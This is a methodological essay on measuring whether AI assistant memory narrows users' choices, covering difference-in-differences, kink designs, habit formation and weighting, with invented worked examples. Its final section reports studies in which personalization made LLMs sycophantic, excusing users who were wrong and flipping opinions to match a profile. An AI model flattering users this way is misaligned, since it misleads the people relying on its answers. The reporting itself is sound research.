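Paying users have the wider range in both months, so comparing the groups only in May would suggest that the upgrade widened people's choices. Comparing paying users before and after the upgrade would attribute the whole 0.12-nat fall in their entropy to it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 0.05 nats by which free users' entropy fell without the upgrade, which leaves a fall of 0.07 nats, or about 7 percent fewer effective options.

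The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the upgrade, paying users' entropy would also have fallen by 0.05, even if it started at a different level. Researchers can't observe what paying users would have done without the upgrade, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier months. If paying users' entropy had already fallen by 0.07 more than free users' between January and March, the same gap between March and May would probably be a continuation of that trend. Similar trends before April make the assumption more plausible, but they can't rule out something else that affected only paying users in April.

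Trends that are parallel in entropy are generally not parallel in the effective number of options. If both groups' entropy had fallen by 0.05, the effective number would have fallen by 0.33 for paying users and 0.27 for free users, because paying users started higher. The estimate would be zero in entropy but −0.06 in the effective number of options. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

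They should also keep people in the groups they belonged to in March, since some free users may have subscribed in April because they wanted the upgrade.

The difference between automatic and optional memory in June 2025 allows a similar calculation. Suppose 85 percent of free users outside Europe and 45 percent in Europe got the upgrade, and entropy fell by 0.02 nats more outside Europe. Dividing by the 40-point difference gives an effect of −0.05 nats on people who accept memory when it comes on automatically but wouldn't agree to it if asked. This estimate also assumes parallel trends, here between regions with different holidays, languages and news.

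### Launches on different dates

When several groups get a feature at different times, researchers have often estimated a single effect by fitting one regression to all of them, adjusting for each group's usual level and for each month. That estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time, as we would expect if an assistant keeps learning about its users.

Suppose memory reaches American users in month 1 and European users in month 4. It lowers each group's entropy by 0.05 nats in the first month they have it and by another 0.05 each month after that, and nothing else changes.

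| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American users | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| European users | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.90 |

Between months 3 and 5, Europeans' entropy falls by 0.10 because they get memory. Americans' entropy also falls by 0.10, because the effect of memory on them is still growing. With Americans as the comparison group, the estimated effect on Europeans is zero. The single regression mixes this bad comparison with good ones, so its estimate is too small. With other patterns of launches and growing effects, the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

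Newer estimators compare people who have just received a feature only with people who don't have it yet or never get it. They calculate a separate effect for each launch group and each month since launch, then average those effects. In the example, they would compare Americans with Europeans up to month 3 and correctly find effects of −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15. They couldn't estimate the effect on Europeans, because by month 4 nobody is left without memory. A real launch also leaves no comparison group once everyone has the feature, which makes natural experiments poorly suited to measuring slow effects.

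### An AI assistant and people's investments

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) used a staggered difference-in-differences design to study choices people made with their own money. The data came from Mezzi, a wealth-management platform for US investors, which introduced an assistant running on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger could link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the trades the investors later made, which is rarely possible with the AI companies' own logs.

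In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026) reports that using the assistant raised investment in index funds, which hold a broad set of companies, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. This was an increase of about 23 percent over the level before adoption, which implies that index funds initially made up roughly a third of purchases. Gupta also reports that adopters showed no unusual trend beforehand, and that the change appeared in the month of adoption and lasted for the nine months measured.

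However, investors chose when to start using the assistant. Someone who decides to sort out their savings might start using the assistant and buy an index fund as a result, and their earlier purchases wouldn't predict either. Baldinger therefore also used a change that investors didn't choose. In December 2025, the platform rewrote the assistant's system prompt to encourage recommendations of specific investments, then reversed the change in January. The share of answers with explicit buy recommendations rose from 18 percent to 33 percent, then fell to 6 percent. The share of purchases that went to funds rose by 8 points, then fell by the same amount.

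This is better evidence that the assistant's advice mattered, but the timing allows another explanation. American investors often sell losing stocks in December for tax reasons, and some put the money into funds, so purchases could rise and fall around the new year without any advice. Purchases by investors who didn't use the assistant would help measure that seasonal pattern. The changes in recommendations and purchases also don't match well in size. Recommendations fell much further in January than they had risen in December, yet fund purchases only returned to about where they had started.

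Baldinger mainly compares using this assistant with not using it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stored information. But the assistant received each investor's holdings, and Gupta reports that investors followed advice more often when it drew on those holdings. Other personal information, such as their preferences, had no detectable effect. If that pattern held elsewhere, an assistant's memory of what Ana has cooked might influence her more than its memory of what she says she likes.

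Adopting the assistant helped individual investors diversify. It reduced the return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. But investors may also have become more alike, since Gupta reports that a single fund, Vanguard's VTI, received 54 percent of the assistant's recommendations.

Suppose one investor holds equal amounts of four technology stocks and another holds equal amounts of four bank stocks. Both sell everything and buy the same fund, which holds 100 companies equally. Each person's effective number of companies rises from 4 to 100, and the multiplier for differences between people, exp(JSD), falls from 2 to 1. But if a researcher counts financial products instead of companies, each person goes from four choices to one. A researcher could therefore report either greater variety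 or severe narrowing from the same two purchases, depending on which unit they count.

The effect may also depend on what people ask for. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several language models and found that the recommended portfolios were undiversified and favored large companies with a lot of media attention. An investor who asks which stocks to buy might therefore end up with a narrower portfolio than one who asks for general advice. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), a presentation on whether generative AI leads retail investors to herd, also describes the overall effect on them as unclear.

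### A sudden change of slope

Some changes reach everyone at once and leave no comparison group. Researchers can then look for a sudden change in the trend on that date. A regression kink design tests for a change of slope:

D(t) = a + b(t − c) + k × max(0, t − c) + e(t),

where D(t) is diversity at time t, c is the date of the change, b is the slope before it and e(t) is noise. The coefficient k is the change in slope. If entropy fell by 0.01 nats a month before a launch and by 0.03 a month after it, k would be −0.02. A drop that happened all at once would instead appear as a jump in level, which a regression discontinuity design tests for.

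Qiu and colleagues used this design to test whether updates to OpenAI's models reduced the diversity of what people wrote to them. New versions learn from recent human data, which may already reflect the influence of chatbots. If this creates a feedback loop, diversity should fall faster after each update. They analyzed an early release of WildChat with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use and focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

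They had data for three switches between model versions, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The table shows the direction of change for three of their measures, all applied to the same value-related concepts. Their main measure is lineage diversity. Depth diversity uses the same tree of related concepts, but is based on how deep the concepts sit in it.

| Measure | GPT-4 switch | First GPT-3.5 switch | Second GPT-3.5 switch | Same users over time |
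|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p = 0.07 |
| Topic entropy | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p < 0.05 | Up, p = 0.06 | Down, p < 0.05 |
| Depth diversity | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p = 0.41 | Down, p = 0.98 |

The main measure supports the hypothesis at every switch, but the other measures give it little support at the last switch. Trends over the whole year were also mixed. The diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell with both models. They suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, though they doubt that this explains the difference in value-related concepts.

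The average WildChat user had only five conversations, so most of the people writing after a switch were probably not the same people who wrote before it. To address this, Qiu and colleagues estimated how each person's diversity changed with the number of updates so far, using the most active 1 percent of users, about 1,670 people (last column of the table). They adjusted for the date, the language, how far each person was through their time on the site, and other factors.

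All six versions of this analysis gave a negative estimate, but only two were significant. Those two used topic entropy and a measure of how little the topics of different conversations overlap, both of which Qiu and colleagues treat as secondary. Because all six tests use messages from the same group of people, together they are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be. With independent tests, chance alone would produce two or more significant results only about 3 percent of the time.

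### Why time is a risky dividing line

Kink designs usually depend on a rule rather than a date. For example, unemployment benefits may rise with past earnings up to a cap. People who earned slightly less than the cap are much like people who earned slightly more, so if the relationship between past earnings and time unemployed bends right at the cap, the benefit is a likely cause. A kink design based on a date compares different weeks, and anything else that changed between them could also bend the trend.

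A smooth curve can also look like a kink. Suppose average entropy starts at 2.00 and has fallen by 0.002t² after t months, so it falls faster every month with no sudden change. A straight line fitted to the first six months has a slope of −0.012, and a line fitted to the next six has a slope of −0.036. The difference of −0.024 looks like a kink at month 6, but lines fitted on either side of any other date in that year would differ in slope by the same amount.

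Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other changes over time could have affected their results, and they call the evidence early-stage. Their study has one advantage over a study of ChatGPT itself, which is that the WildChat site usually switched to new versions after OpenAI released them, so the publicity for a release and the change in the model happened on different dates. Even so, a real kink would show only that the update affected what people wrote. Longer or more cautious answers from the new version could have that effect without any feedback loop through its training data.

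The study tests model updates, not memory, because the WildChat site used OpenAI's models without ChatGPT's memory feature. But if a model update alone can reduce the diversity of people's messages, researchers studying a memory feature released alongside a new model could easily mistake the new model's effect for an effect of memory.

### What else changes on a launch date

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI improved memory for Plus and Pro users and made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for everyone. Comparing subscribers with free users would remove the new model's effect only if the model affected both groups equally. That is unlikely, because paying users could keep the old model for three months and free users couldn't. On the web, the new model also made better use of past chats for subscribers in particular.

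The June 4 upgrade is a better candidate, because for a few weeks American subscribers had it and subscribers elsewhere didn't. But OpenAI announced product changes on ten other dates that month. On June 24, for instance, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give better answers when people ask for advice, plan something or shop, which would directly affect Ana's dinner requests. The men's football World Cup, held partly in the United States, also began a week after the memory upgrade. If it led Americans to ask about football more than other people did, their range of topics could have shrunk even without the upgrade.

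Addressing some of these problems requires one more subtraction. Free users in the United States didn't get the upgrade on June 4 either, so their behavior can show what else was changing there. The entropy changes in this table are invented.

| Change in entropy during June | Subscribers | Free users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Other countries | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

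The estimated effect is −0.06 − (−0.02) = −0.04 nats. This calculation removes the effects of anything that affected all Americans equally, such as the World Cup, and anything that affected all subscribers equally, such as a new model for paying users. It can't remove the effect of a change that reached only American subscribers, such as the personal finance tool OpenAI gave Plus users in the United States on June 26, which could have widened the range of topics they discussed. The researcher would also have to leave out British free users, who began to see ads on the day of the memory upgrade.

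Publicity can itself change behavior. OpenAI said it would notify users in ChatGPT when the upgrade reached them, and this notice could prompt people to review and correct their stored memories or try requests they had never made. The notice would also help outside researchers, because panel members could report the date they saw it. OpenAI let users return to the old system, and some did, so researchers should compare people by whether they were offered the upgrade.

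A launch can also bring in new users, which changes the average range even if existing users behave as before. Following only people who were active before the launch avoids this, though the launch may cause some of them to leave.

### Checks on a result

Researchers can repeat the analysis on placebo dates, when memory didn't change. If 12 out of 50 such dates produce a gap at least as large as the one at the launch, a gap of that size is ordinary, and the launch is poor evidence about memory. This check is especially useful for studies with millions of users, because their usual margins of error are tiny but don't account for the launch being a single event in a single month.

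OpenAI's retirements of old models are particularly informative. On March 11, 2026, it removed the GPT-5.1 models and moved existing conversations to newer models, with no announced change to memory. Comparing people who had used GPT-5.1 with people already using the newer models would show how much a change of model alone affects the range of requests users make. People who stick with an older model may be unusual, so the result might not apply to everyone.

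Outcomes that memory shouldn't affect can provide another check. In April 2026, ChatGPT began giving "Fast answers" to common factual questions without using past chats or memory. If the variety of those questions fell as sharply after the June upgrade as the variety of requests for advice, the cause would probably be something broader, such as the season. But this check could miss a real effect if memory had changed the users themselves, since they might then ask fewer kinds of factual questions too.

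People who had turned memory off are perhaps the most useful comparison, because they got the same new models, buttons and publicity as everyone else. In April 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT wouldn't use past conversations by default for people who had already opted out of memory. If entropy fell by 0.12 nats among people with memory on and by 0.10 nats among people with it off, memory could explain only about 0.02 nats of the fall. The two groups differ, but difference-in-differences requires only that their trends would have been similar without the change.

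Researchers should group people by the setting they had before the launch, since some will change it afterwards. Other promotions can also lead people to change their settings. In December 2025, OpenAI offered people a summary of their year with ChatGPT, but only if they had turned on both saved memory and chat history. Some people may have turned memory on just to see the summary.

### Outages and forced changes

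An outage lets researchers compare what people do with and without a service, and users don't choose to be affected. GPT-4 was missing from the WildChat site from July to November 2023, while GPT-3.5 remained available. Qiu and colleagues treated this gap as a nuisance and adjusted for it. The gap would be hard to use as an experiment because people who wanted GPT-4 could go elsewhere for those four months, and those who came back may have been unusual.

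A company's mistakes can be more useful than a complete outage, because people keep using the product. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings and accidentally did the same at the Extended setting, which it restored on February 4. Users had no warning, so a researcher with access to the logs could compare their requests before, during and after those 25 days.

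None of these cases removed the assistant's memory of its users. If a fault disabled memory for some users but left the rest of the product working, it would create a short switch-off test. A one-day fault would cover only one of Ana's dinners, so a study would have to compare the suggestions that a very large number of users accepted that day.

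## Narrowing that would have happened without the assistant

Ana could settle on Thai and Italian food without ever using an assistant. A new cook has to try dishes to find out which ones she likes, but each new dish is less likely than the last to become her favorite. If she tries them in random order, the fourth has a one in four chance of being the best so far, and the fiftieth only one in fifty. Eventually she will mostly repeat dishes she knows. A study that follows people from the start of something new, such as living alone or using an assistant, will probably record some of this learning, and researchers could mistake it for an effect of the assistant's memory.

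### Habits at the supermarket

Shoppers can form strong habits without an assistant. According to Neuroscience News, researchers at University College London and the data company Dunnhumby analyzed the purchases of over 280,000 supermarket shoppers in six categories, including beer, bread, coffee and yogurt. The longer someone had been buying one product, the less likely they were to try another. When the researchers sent out coupons for new products, people who had recently switched brands were twice as likely to use them.

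However, people's overall rate of trying new products was stable over many years. A shopper might buy the same coffee for months, switch, and then begin another long run. Habit produced runs of repetition but no steady decline in range. If a memory study recruits people just as they start using an assistant, most of them may be in the exploring phase of such a cycle, and their average range would then fall for a while whether or not the assistant had memory.

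The link between long runs and loyalty could also come partly from differences between people. Shoppers who never try a new coffee have very long runs, so they make up a large share of the people in a long run at any given time. Recent switchers include many people who switch all the time and would welcome any coupon. To show that repetition itself strengthens a habit, researchers have to separate its effect from these differences.

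In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that people were more likely to buy a brand of packaged goods if they had bought it before, even after flexible controls for differences in taste. Temporary tastes that lasted for several purchases didn't explain the pattern either. Of the three explanations they tested for the remaining effect, the data were consistent with loyalty that grows out of past purchases, but not with the effort of searching for alternatives or learning about the products.

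Experiments suggest that choosing something can make people like it more. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes a study in which people chose between hidden holiday destinations by pressing one of two keys. Their choices were effectively random, yet they later rated the destinations they had "chosen" more favorably. In one of the paper's own experiments, people chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidates liked cats or dogs. They became more likely to agree with a political belief that their candidate revealed later. If food works the same way, a Thai curry that Ana picks by chance could make her keener on other Thai dishes.

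### Stable taste and state dependence

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two reasons why people who did something before are more likely to do it again. In true state dependence, the past choice changes the person or their circumstances, so an otherwise identical person who hadn't made that choice would behave differently now. In spurious state dependence, the past choice has no such effect, and people repeat it because of a lasting difference that already made them more likely to choose it.

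Suppose half of a group cooks Thai food on 80 percent of evenings and the other half cooks it on 20 percent. Everyone chooses afresh each night, so yesterday's dinner has no effect on today's. Of the people who cooked Thai yesterday, 80 percent belong to the half that cooks it often, so 68 percent of all those who cooked it yesterday cook it again today. Among people who cooked something else yesterday, only 32 percent cook Thai today. A researcher who pooled everyone would wrongly conclude that cooking Thai one night raises the chance of cooking it the next by 36 percentage points.

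Heckman's remedy is to give each person their own intercept in the regression, which compares people with their own average. With short records, this creates an error in the other direction. A researcher with only 12 dinners per person will find that a Thai dinner appears to lower the chance of another by about 9 percentage points. This happens because each person's average is calculated from those same 12 dinners, so each Thai dinner leaves fewer for the other evenings.

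Heckman applied a more general model to married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, past work made later work more likely, even after accounting for unmeasured differences between women. The effect was weak for younger women. Methods that accounted poorly for these differences greatly overstated the effect.

Records also rarely start when the habit does. If a study begins in 2026 and Ana has cooked for ten years, earlier dinners that nobody recorded have already influenced the first one in the data. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) tested common shortcuts for this problem on simulated data and real shopping panels. They found that estimates of state dependence could be wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. A study of existing assistant users may lack both their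 earlier choices and the memories their assistant had already stored.

### An urn with no assistant

A simple game shows how someone could settle into a pattern by luck. Ana has an urn with five balls, one for each of five cuisines. Every evening she draws a ball at random, cooks that cuisine, and puts the ball back along with another of the same kind. She starts with no favorite, so the chance of Thai food on the first evening is 1/5, or 20 percent. If she draws Thai, the chance of Thai on the second evening rises to 2/6, or 33 percent. After two Thai dinners it is 3/7, or 43 percent.

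The table shows average results for people who play this game. The effective number is calculated from the balls in the urn, which represent the chances for the next dinner.

| Dinners cooked so far | Effective number of cuisines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 3.8 |
| 365 | 3.6 |

About two-thirds of the year's fall happens in the first ten dinners. People also end up with different favorites, although they all began with identical urns. A researcher who first met them after a year would probably think they had always had different tastes.

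The researcher couldn't correct this impression by studying their dinners more closely. The chance that Ana cooks Thai, Thai and then Italian is 1/5 × 2/6 × 1/7, or 1 in 105. The chance of Thai, Italian and then Thai is 1/5 × 1/6 × 2/7, which is also 1 in 105. Every order of the same dinners is equally likely, so the order doesn't show whether habits are forming. People whose tastes never change would produce the same records if every possible mix of tastes were equally common. On average, dinners would even be as varied in December as in January, because early luck already produces repeated dinners in January.

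Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a random half of the group a free Thai dinner and checking whether those people cook more Thai food afterwards. In the holiday experiment, chance likewise determined what people had chosen.

With stronger habits, the recorded dinners would narrow too. Suppose the chance of each cuisine depends on the square of its number of balls. One Thai dinner then raises the chance of another to 4/8, or 50 percent, two raise it to 69 percent, and three raise it to 80 percent. Eventually Ana cooks only one cuisine. If her assistant had gained memory in January, a researcher running a before-and-after study would attribute the whole decline in variety to memory.

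Hornsby and Love simulated a similar process with a model that adjusts its preferences to fit its latest choice. It began with no preference between two kinds of product and made 10,000 choices between them. By chance, it picked one kind more often at first, and this developed into a strong preference.

Something similar happens when people use chatbots, at least in how they phrase things. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users' phrasing settled early even though the site had no memory feature, and phrasings from their early sessions were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. Their requests remained much more varied than their phrasing. So behavior can settle quickly even when the assistant doesn't remember users, but some aspects of it may be affected far more than others.

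Experience doesn't always reduce range, either. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of different purposes and subjects fell over time among Copilot users but rose among WildChat users with low or moderate activity. Karnam and colleagues found that people who donated their ChatGPT data also asked about a widening range of topics. These trends partly reflect how much people used the assistants, but they are still a reason not to assume that the range of users without the memory feature would have stayed constant or fallen.

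### Why rich memories go with narrow choices

Software is more likely to save a preference for a person with settled habits. Suppose it saves a favorite cuisine if at least five of a user's ten latest dinner requests name the same one. A user who asks for Thai food half the time has at least a 62 percent chance of getting a saved favorite, while a user who chooses equally among ten cuisines has less than a 2 percent chance. People with saved favorites would therefore have a much narrower range than people without them, even before the software had used any saved favorite in an answer.

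This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. It makes comparing users who have detailed profiles with users who have sparse ones nearly useless as evidence that memory narrows people. How much people use the assistant can bias the same comparison in the other direction.

Differences that existed from the start cause a similar problem. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who would become frequent Copilot users already behaved differently early in their histories. On average, programming accounted for 8.9 percent of conversations in the most active group and 5.1 percent in the least active, while travel accounted for 1.2 and 3.2 percent. They estimated that differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as changes within individual users' histories. A study that attributed differences between frequent and occasional users to memory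 exposure would mostly be measuring how these people already differed when they started using the assistant.

People who leave memory on may differ in other ways from people who turn it off. Users with fixed routines might keep it on because its suggestions fit, while more adventurous users might turn it off after getting similar suggestions repeatedly. This would make memory appear to narrow behavior more than it does. Adventurous users might instead keep it on to avoid hearing the same idea twice, which would make memory appear to narrow behavior less than it does.

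Researchers studying recommender systems faced this ambiguity before assistants had memory. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analyzed what more than 100 million subscribers listened to and scored each listener by how similar their songs were to one another. Music that people found for themselves was almost always more varied than music from algorithmic playlists and radio. Listeners whose music became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted from algorithmic listening towards their own collections.

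The algorithms may have been keeping these listeners from more varied music. Or their tastes may have changed first, as when a listener becomes curious about jazz and then starts searching for it. Anderson and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. They state that their data can't show whether the algorithms caused the difference. Their comparison of where people's music came from uses streams from July 2019, so some of the gap between people whose listening became more varied and those whose listening became less so may have existed a year earlier.

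Age could also contribute. Compared with listeners aged 18 to 24, those over 45 had less variety in the music they chose themselves and more variety in their algorithmic listening. In a study of memory, age would be a confounder if older users were also more likely to keep the default settings.

The podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues avoided these problems by assigning recommendations at random, and it suggested that personalization can narrow what people play. That makes a causal explanation of the music data more plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the pattern is causal, because it involved people new to podcasts and lasted two weeks.

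When an assistant has memory, it and its user may influence each other at the same time. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure, or both. They give the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Knowing which came first helps but doesn't establish the cause, since a third factor could have led to both the isolation and the assistant use.

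### When past choices are both cause and effect

Researchers usually handle a confounder by comparing people who have the same value of it. Past choices are harder to handle. They are a confounder because they affect whether people keep memory on, but they may also be part of the result, since having memory on earlier may have affected them.

Suppose a company gives memory to a random half of 2,000 users for six months and withholds it from the rest. In June, everyone chooses whether to have memory for the remaining six months. By then, memory has increased the share of people with settled habits from 40 to 60 percent. Memory suits settled people, so 80 percent of them choose it, compared with 40 percent of people whose habits are still varied. By December, settled people have a range of 5 and varied people a range of 8, with either figure 0.5 lower for those who had memory on in the second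 half.

| January to June | Habits in June | People | Choose memory for July to December | Choose no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Settled | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| Memory | Varied | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| No memory | Settled | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| No memory | Varied | 600 | 240 | 360 |

If everyone had memory all year, 60 percent would be settled and the average range in December would be 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 5.7. If nobody had it, the average would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8. The true effect of a year with memory is therefore −1.1 options. Having memory on in the second half of the year contributes −0.5, and the habits people formed in the first half contribute −0.6.

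A simple comparison exaggerates the effect. The 640 people who had memory all year have an average range of 5.25, compared with 7.45 for the 440 who never had it, a difference of −2.2. Settled people are overrepresented in the first group because they chose to keep memory.

Comparing people with the same habits in June understates memory's effect. Settled people with memory all year average 4.5, and those who never had it average 5. The difference among varied people is also −0.5. This comparison removes the bias in who chose memory, but it also removes the −0.6 effect memory had by making people settled. A regression that controls for last month's entropy can understate the effect for the same reason. Controlling for a baseline measured before anyone had memory is still safe.

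Inverse-probability weighting solves this without comparing people by their habits in June. It weights each person by 1 divided by the probability of choosing the setting they chose, given their habits at the time. Among the people who started without memory, only 20 percent of the settled ones stayed without it. Each of those 80 people therefore counts as 5, and together they represent all 400 settled people in that half. The varied people had a 60 percent probability of staying without memory, so each of the 360 who did counts as 1.67, and together they represent 600. The weighted average is (400 × 5 + 600 × 8) / 1,000 = 6.8, the correct figure.

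In the other half, the 480 settled people represent 600 and the 160 varied people represent 400, giving the correct average of 5.7.

| Comparison of a full year with and without memory | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Simple averages | −2.2 |
| People with the same habits in June | −0.5 |
| Weighted averages | −1.1 |

Weighting makes the average less precise because a few people count several times. The weighted average for the 440 people who never had memory is about as precise as an unweighted average of 333 people. If only 2 percent of settled people had gone without memory, each of them would have counted as 50 people. If none had, the method would have had nobody to represent settled people without memory. Researchers can see these problems in the data.

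The result depends on an assumption that researchers can't check, which is that among people with the same recorded history, the choice of setting is unrelated to anything else that affects their later range. Suppose some people became very busy in July and nobody recorded it. They might keep memory on because it saves time, and also cook fewer kinds of dinner because they are tired. Their busyness could produce the whole 0.5 difference between people with the same habits, even if memory had no effect in the second half. The table of counts and the December ranges would look the same as if memory had caused the difference.

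More data on the same variables wouldn't help. Researchers could make the assumption more believable by asking people about their workload, health and household before each choice of setting. They could also calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both memory use and range to explain the result.

In this example, the company can more safely use an intention-to-treat analysis based on the random assignment in January. The group that started with memory averages 5.88 in December, and the group that started without it averages 6.52. The difference of −0.64 is a fair estimate of the effect of starting with memory for six months and then having a free choice. This is a narrower question than the one behind the weighted estimate, but answering it requires no assumption about why people chose as they did in June.

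### Life events and seasons

Life changes can alter a person's range by much more than half an option. A new baby might reduce Ana's cooking to four quick dishes, while a new partner from Mexico might introduce her to ten. Moving to a small town could make some ingredients unavailable, and moving to a large city could make more available. Heckman illustrates this kind of change with an urn from which someone regularly removes random balls and adds others, regardless of what the owner has drawn. Past choices still help predict later ones, but less as time passes.

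In the Spotify data, the correlation between listeners' variety scores in two neighbouring months was 0.72, and after a year it was still 0.56. The weaker this correlation, the less a baseline measurement helps a trial. The earlier calculations for a holdout assumed a correlation of 0.7, which roughly halves the number of people required. With a correlation of 0.56, the trial would still need about 69 percent as many people as it would without a baseline. The correlation may be different for dinners than for music, so a pilot study should measure it directly.

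Life events are especially misleading when they also change what the assistant stores. Suppose Ana is diagnosed with coeliac disease and tells her assistant that she can't eat gluten. The assistant saves this, and her effective number of dinners then falls from 8 to 5. The drop follows the new memory, but Ana would have given up gluten anyway, and the memory might even have helped her find more dishes she could eat. The right comparison is with a newly diagnosed person whose assistant has no memory.

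The order of events can sometimes rule out memory as the cause. If Ana's range had already narrowed in May, a memory saved in June can't have caused it. A memory saved before the narrowing is much weaker evidence that memory was the cause, because people often announce a change before they make it. If someone writes in December, "I'm going vegan in January," the assistant saves the memory a month before their diet changes.

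Seasons affect many people at once and can hide an effect or imitate one. Suppose people's dinners normally have a range of 6 in July and 7 in December, when they cook for holidays and guests. If the assistant gains memory in September and this lowers everyone's range by 0.5, the December figure will be 6.5. A before-and-after study comparing July with December would make memory appear to have widened their choices by half an option. Comparing December with the previous December would remove the usual seasonal pattern, but people would also be a year older and have had another year to form habits.

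A randomized control group accounts for narrowing caused by life events or seasons. Without one, researchers should ask about major life events every month and record when each began, because a questionnaire at the end of the year may not establish when a change such as a new diet started.

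## What results would show that memory narrowed choices

A randomly assigned control group accounts for babies, diets and holiday cooking, but a gap between the groups can still have several causes. The assistant's memory may have changed Ana herself, changed only the answers she gets, or affected which people stayed until the end. Before the trial starts, researchers should write down what each explanation predicts, including the results that would count against the one they favor.

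### Predictions that can fail

In this table, a gap means that people assigned to have memory show a smaller average range than people assigned to go without it.

| Explanation | Do the random groups diverge? | Does the gap grow with exposure? | Does it remain with memory off? | Does it appear in choices made without the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory narrows the user | Yes | Yes, until habits settle | Yes, though it may fade | Yes |
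| Memory narrows only the answers | Yes | Perhaps, as the profile changes | No | No |
| Habit | No | No | No | No |
| Lower use | Only in scores not corrected for volume | Only if use keeps falling | Only if use stays lower | No |
| A new model | No | No | No | No |
| Selective departure | Yes | Yes, as more people leave | Yes | Yes |

If users with memory make a narrower range of choices than users without it, and the gap is too large to be chance, that is evidence against habit or a new model as the cause, because both affect the two groups equally. A new model could widen an existing gap by making better use of stored memories, but that would still be an effect of memory. If the gap exists only because the memory group used the assistant less, it should disappear when researchers sample the same number of choices from each person.

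Switching memory off separates the first two rows, as does asking people to list dinners without help.

Selective departure would produce the same results as real narrowing in all four columns, so passing all four tests would not be enough to show that memory narrowed choices. If memory kept people with small ranges from leaving, those still in the memory group in December should already have had smaller ranges in January than those still in the other group. If their January scores match and their December scores don't, the people probably changed. But memory might have retained people whose range was about to shrink anyway, so the trial also needs the bounds for dropout.

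In the exposure column, a growing gap would support the idea that memory gradually changes people, but a level gap wouldn't refute it, because an assistant's answers might become less narrow as it learns about more of a user's life. *MemBubble* tested four memory systems on histories that mixed one conversation revealing a preference with up to 100 unrelated ones. With no unrelated conversations, memory reduced the number of distinct answers in a sample of ten by 1.2 to 1.4. With 100, it reduced the number by 0.4 to 0.9. These histories were fixed, though, while Ana talks about dinner every week and may reinforce the same preference each time.

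### Altered profiles

If Ana's dinners are less varied with memory on, the cause could be the information in her profile or just the extra text it adds to the model's input. To tell which, researchers can give random subgroups of users different versions of their own profiles for a week, keeping the assistant's instructions the same.

| Text added to the assistant's input | Average choice entropy |
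|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Neutral text as long as the profile | 1.78 |
| Allergies and household size, plus neutral text | 1.76 |
| The user's profile from six months earlier | 1.65 |
| The user's current profile | 1.60 |

Extra text would account for only 0.02 nats of the total fall of 0.20, while the details about people's tastes, which the third version leaves out, would account for 0.16.

The outdated profile also shows whether people follow its content. Suppose Ana mostly cooked Italian food six months ago and mostly cooks Thai now. If the old profile leads her to choose Italian dishes, its content is steering her. If she turns them down and asks for Thai, she now holds that preference herself, whatever first caused it.

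Experiments on models suggest that both the content of a user's history and the mere addition of text can change a model's answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from the study of 38 students that MIT News described. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given unrelated filler as long as a student's history, the rate at which it excused users who were in the wrong rose by 9 percentage points. The students' real conversations raised the rate by 12 points, and condensed profiles raised it by 45. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which Jain and colleagues suspect had more influence than the information about the user. Researchers should also test their filler first, since more than half of the filler texts made Llama 4 Scout produce gibberish.

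When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, so that a user who had favored one side now favored the other, 94.8 percent of the model's opinionated answers flipped too. They also took 1,000 requests that had produced sycophantic answers and repeated them under 20 personalization conditions. The bias was specific to a profile in 5.5 percent of cases and general in 57.8 percent. Neither test measured people's choices, but having any profile may make a model more sycophantic, while the profile's content determines what it says to please the user.

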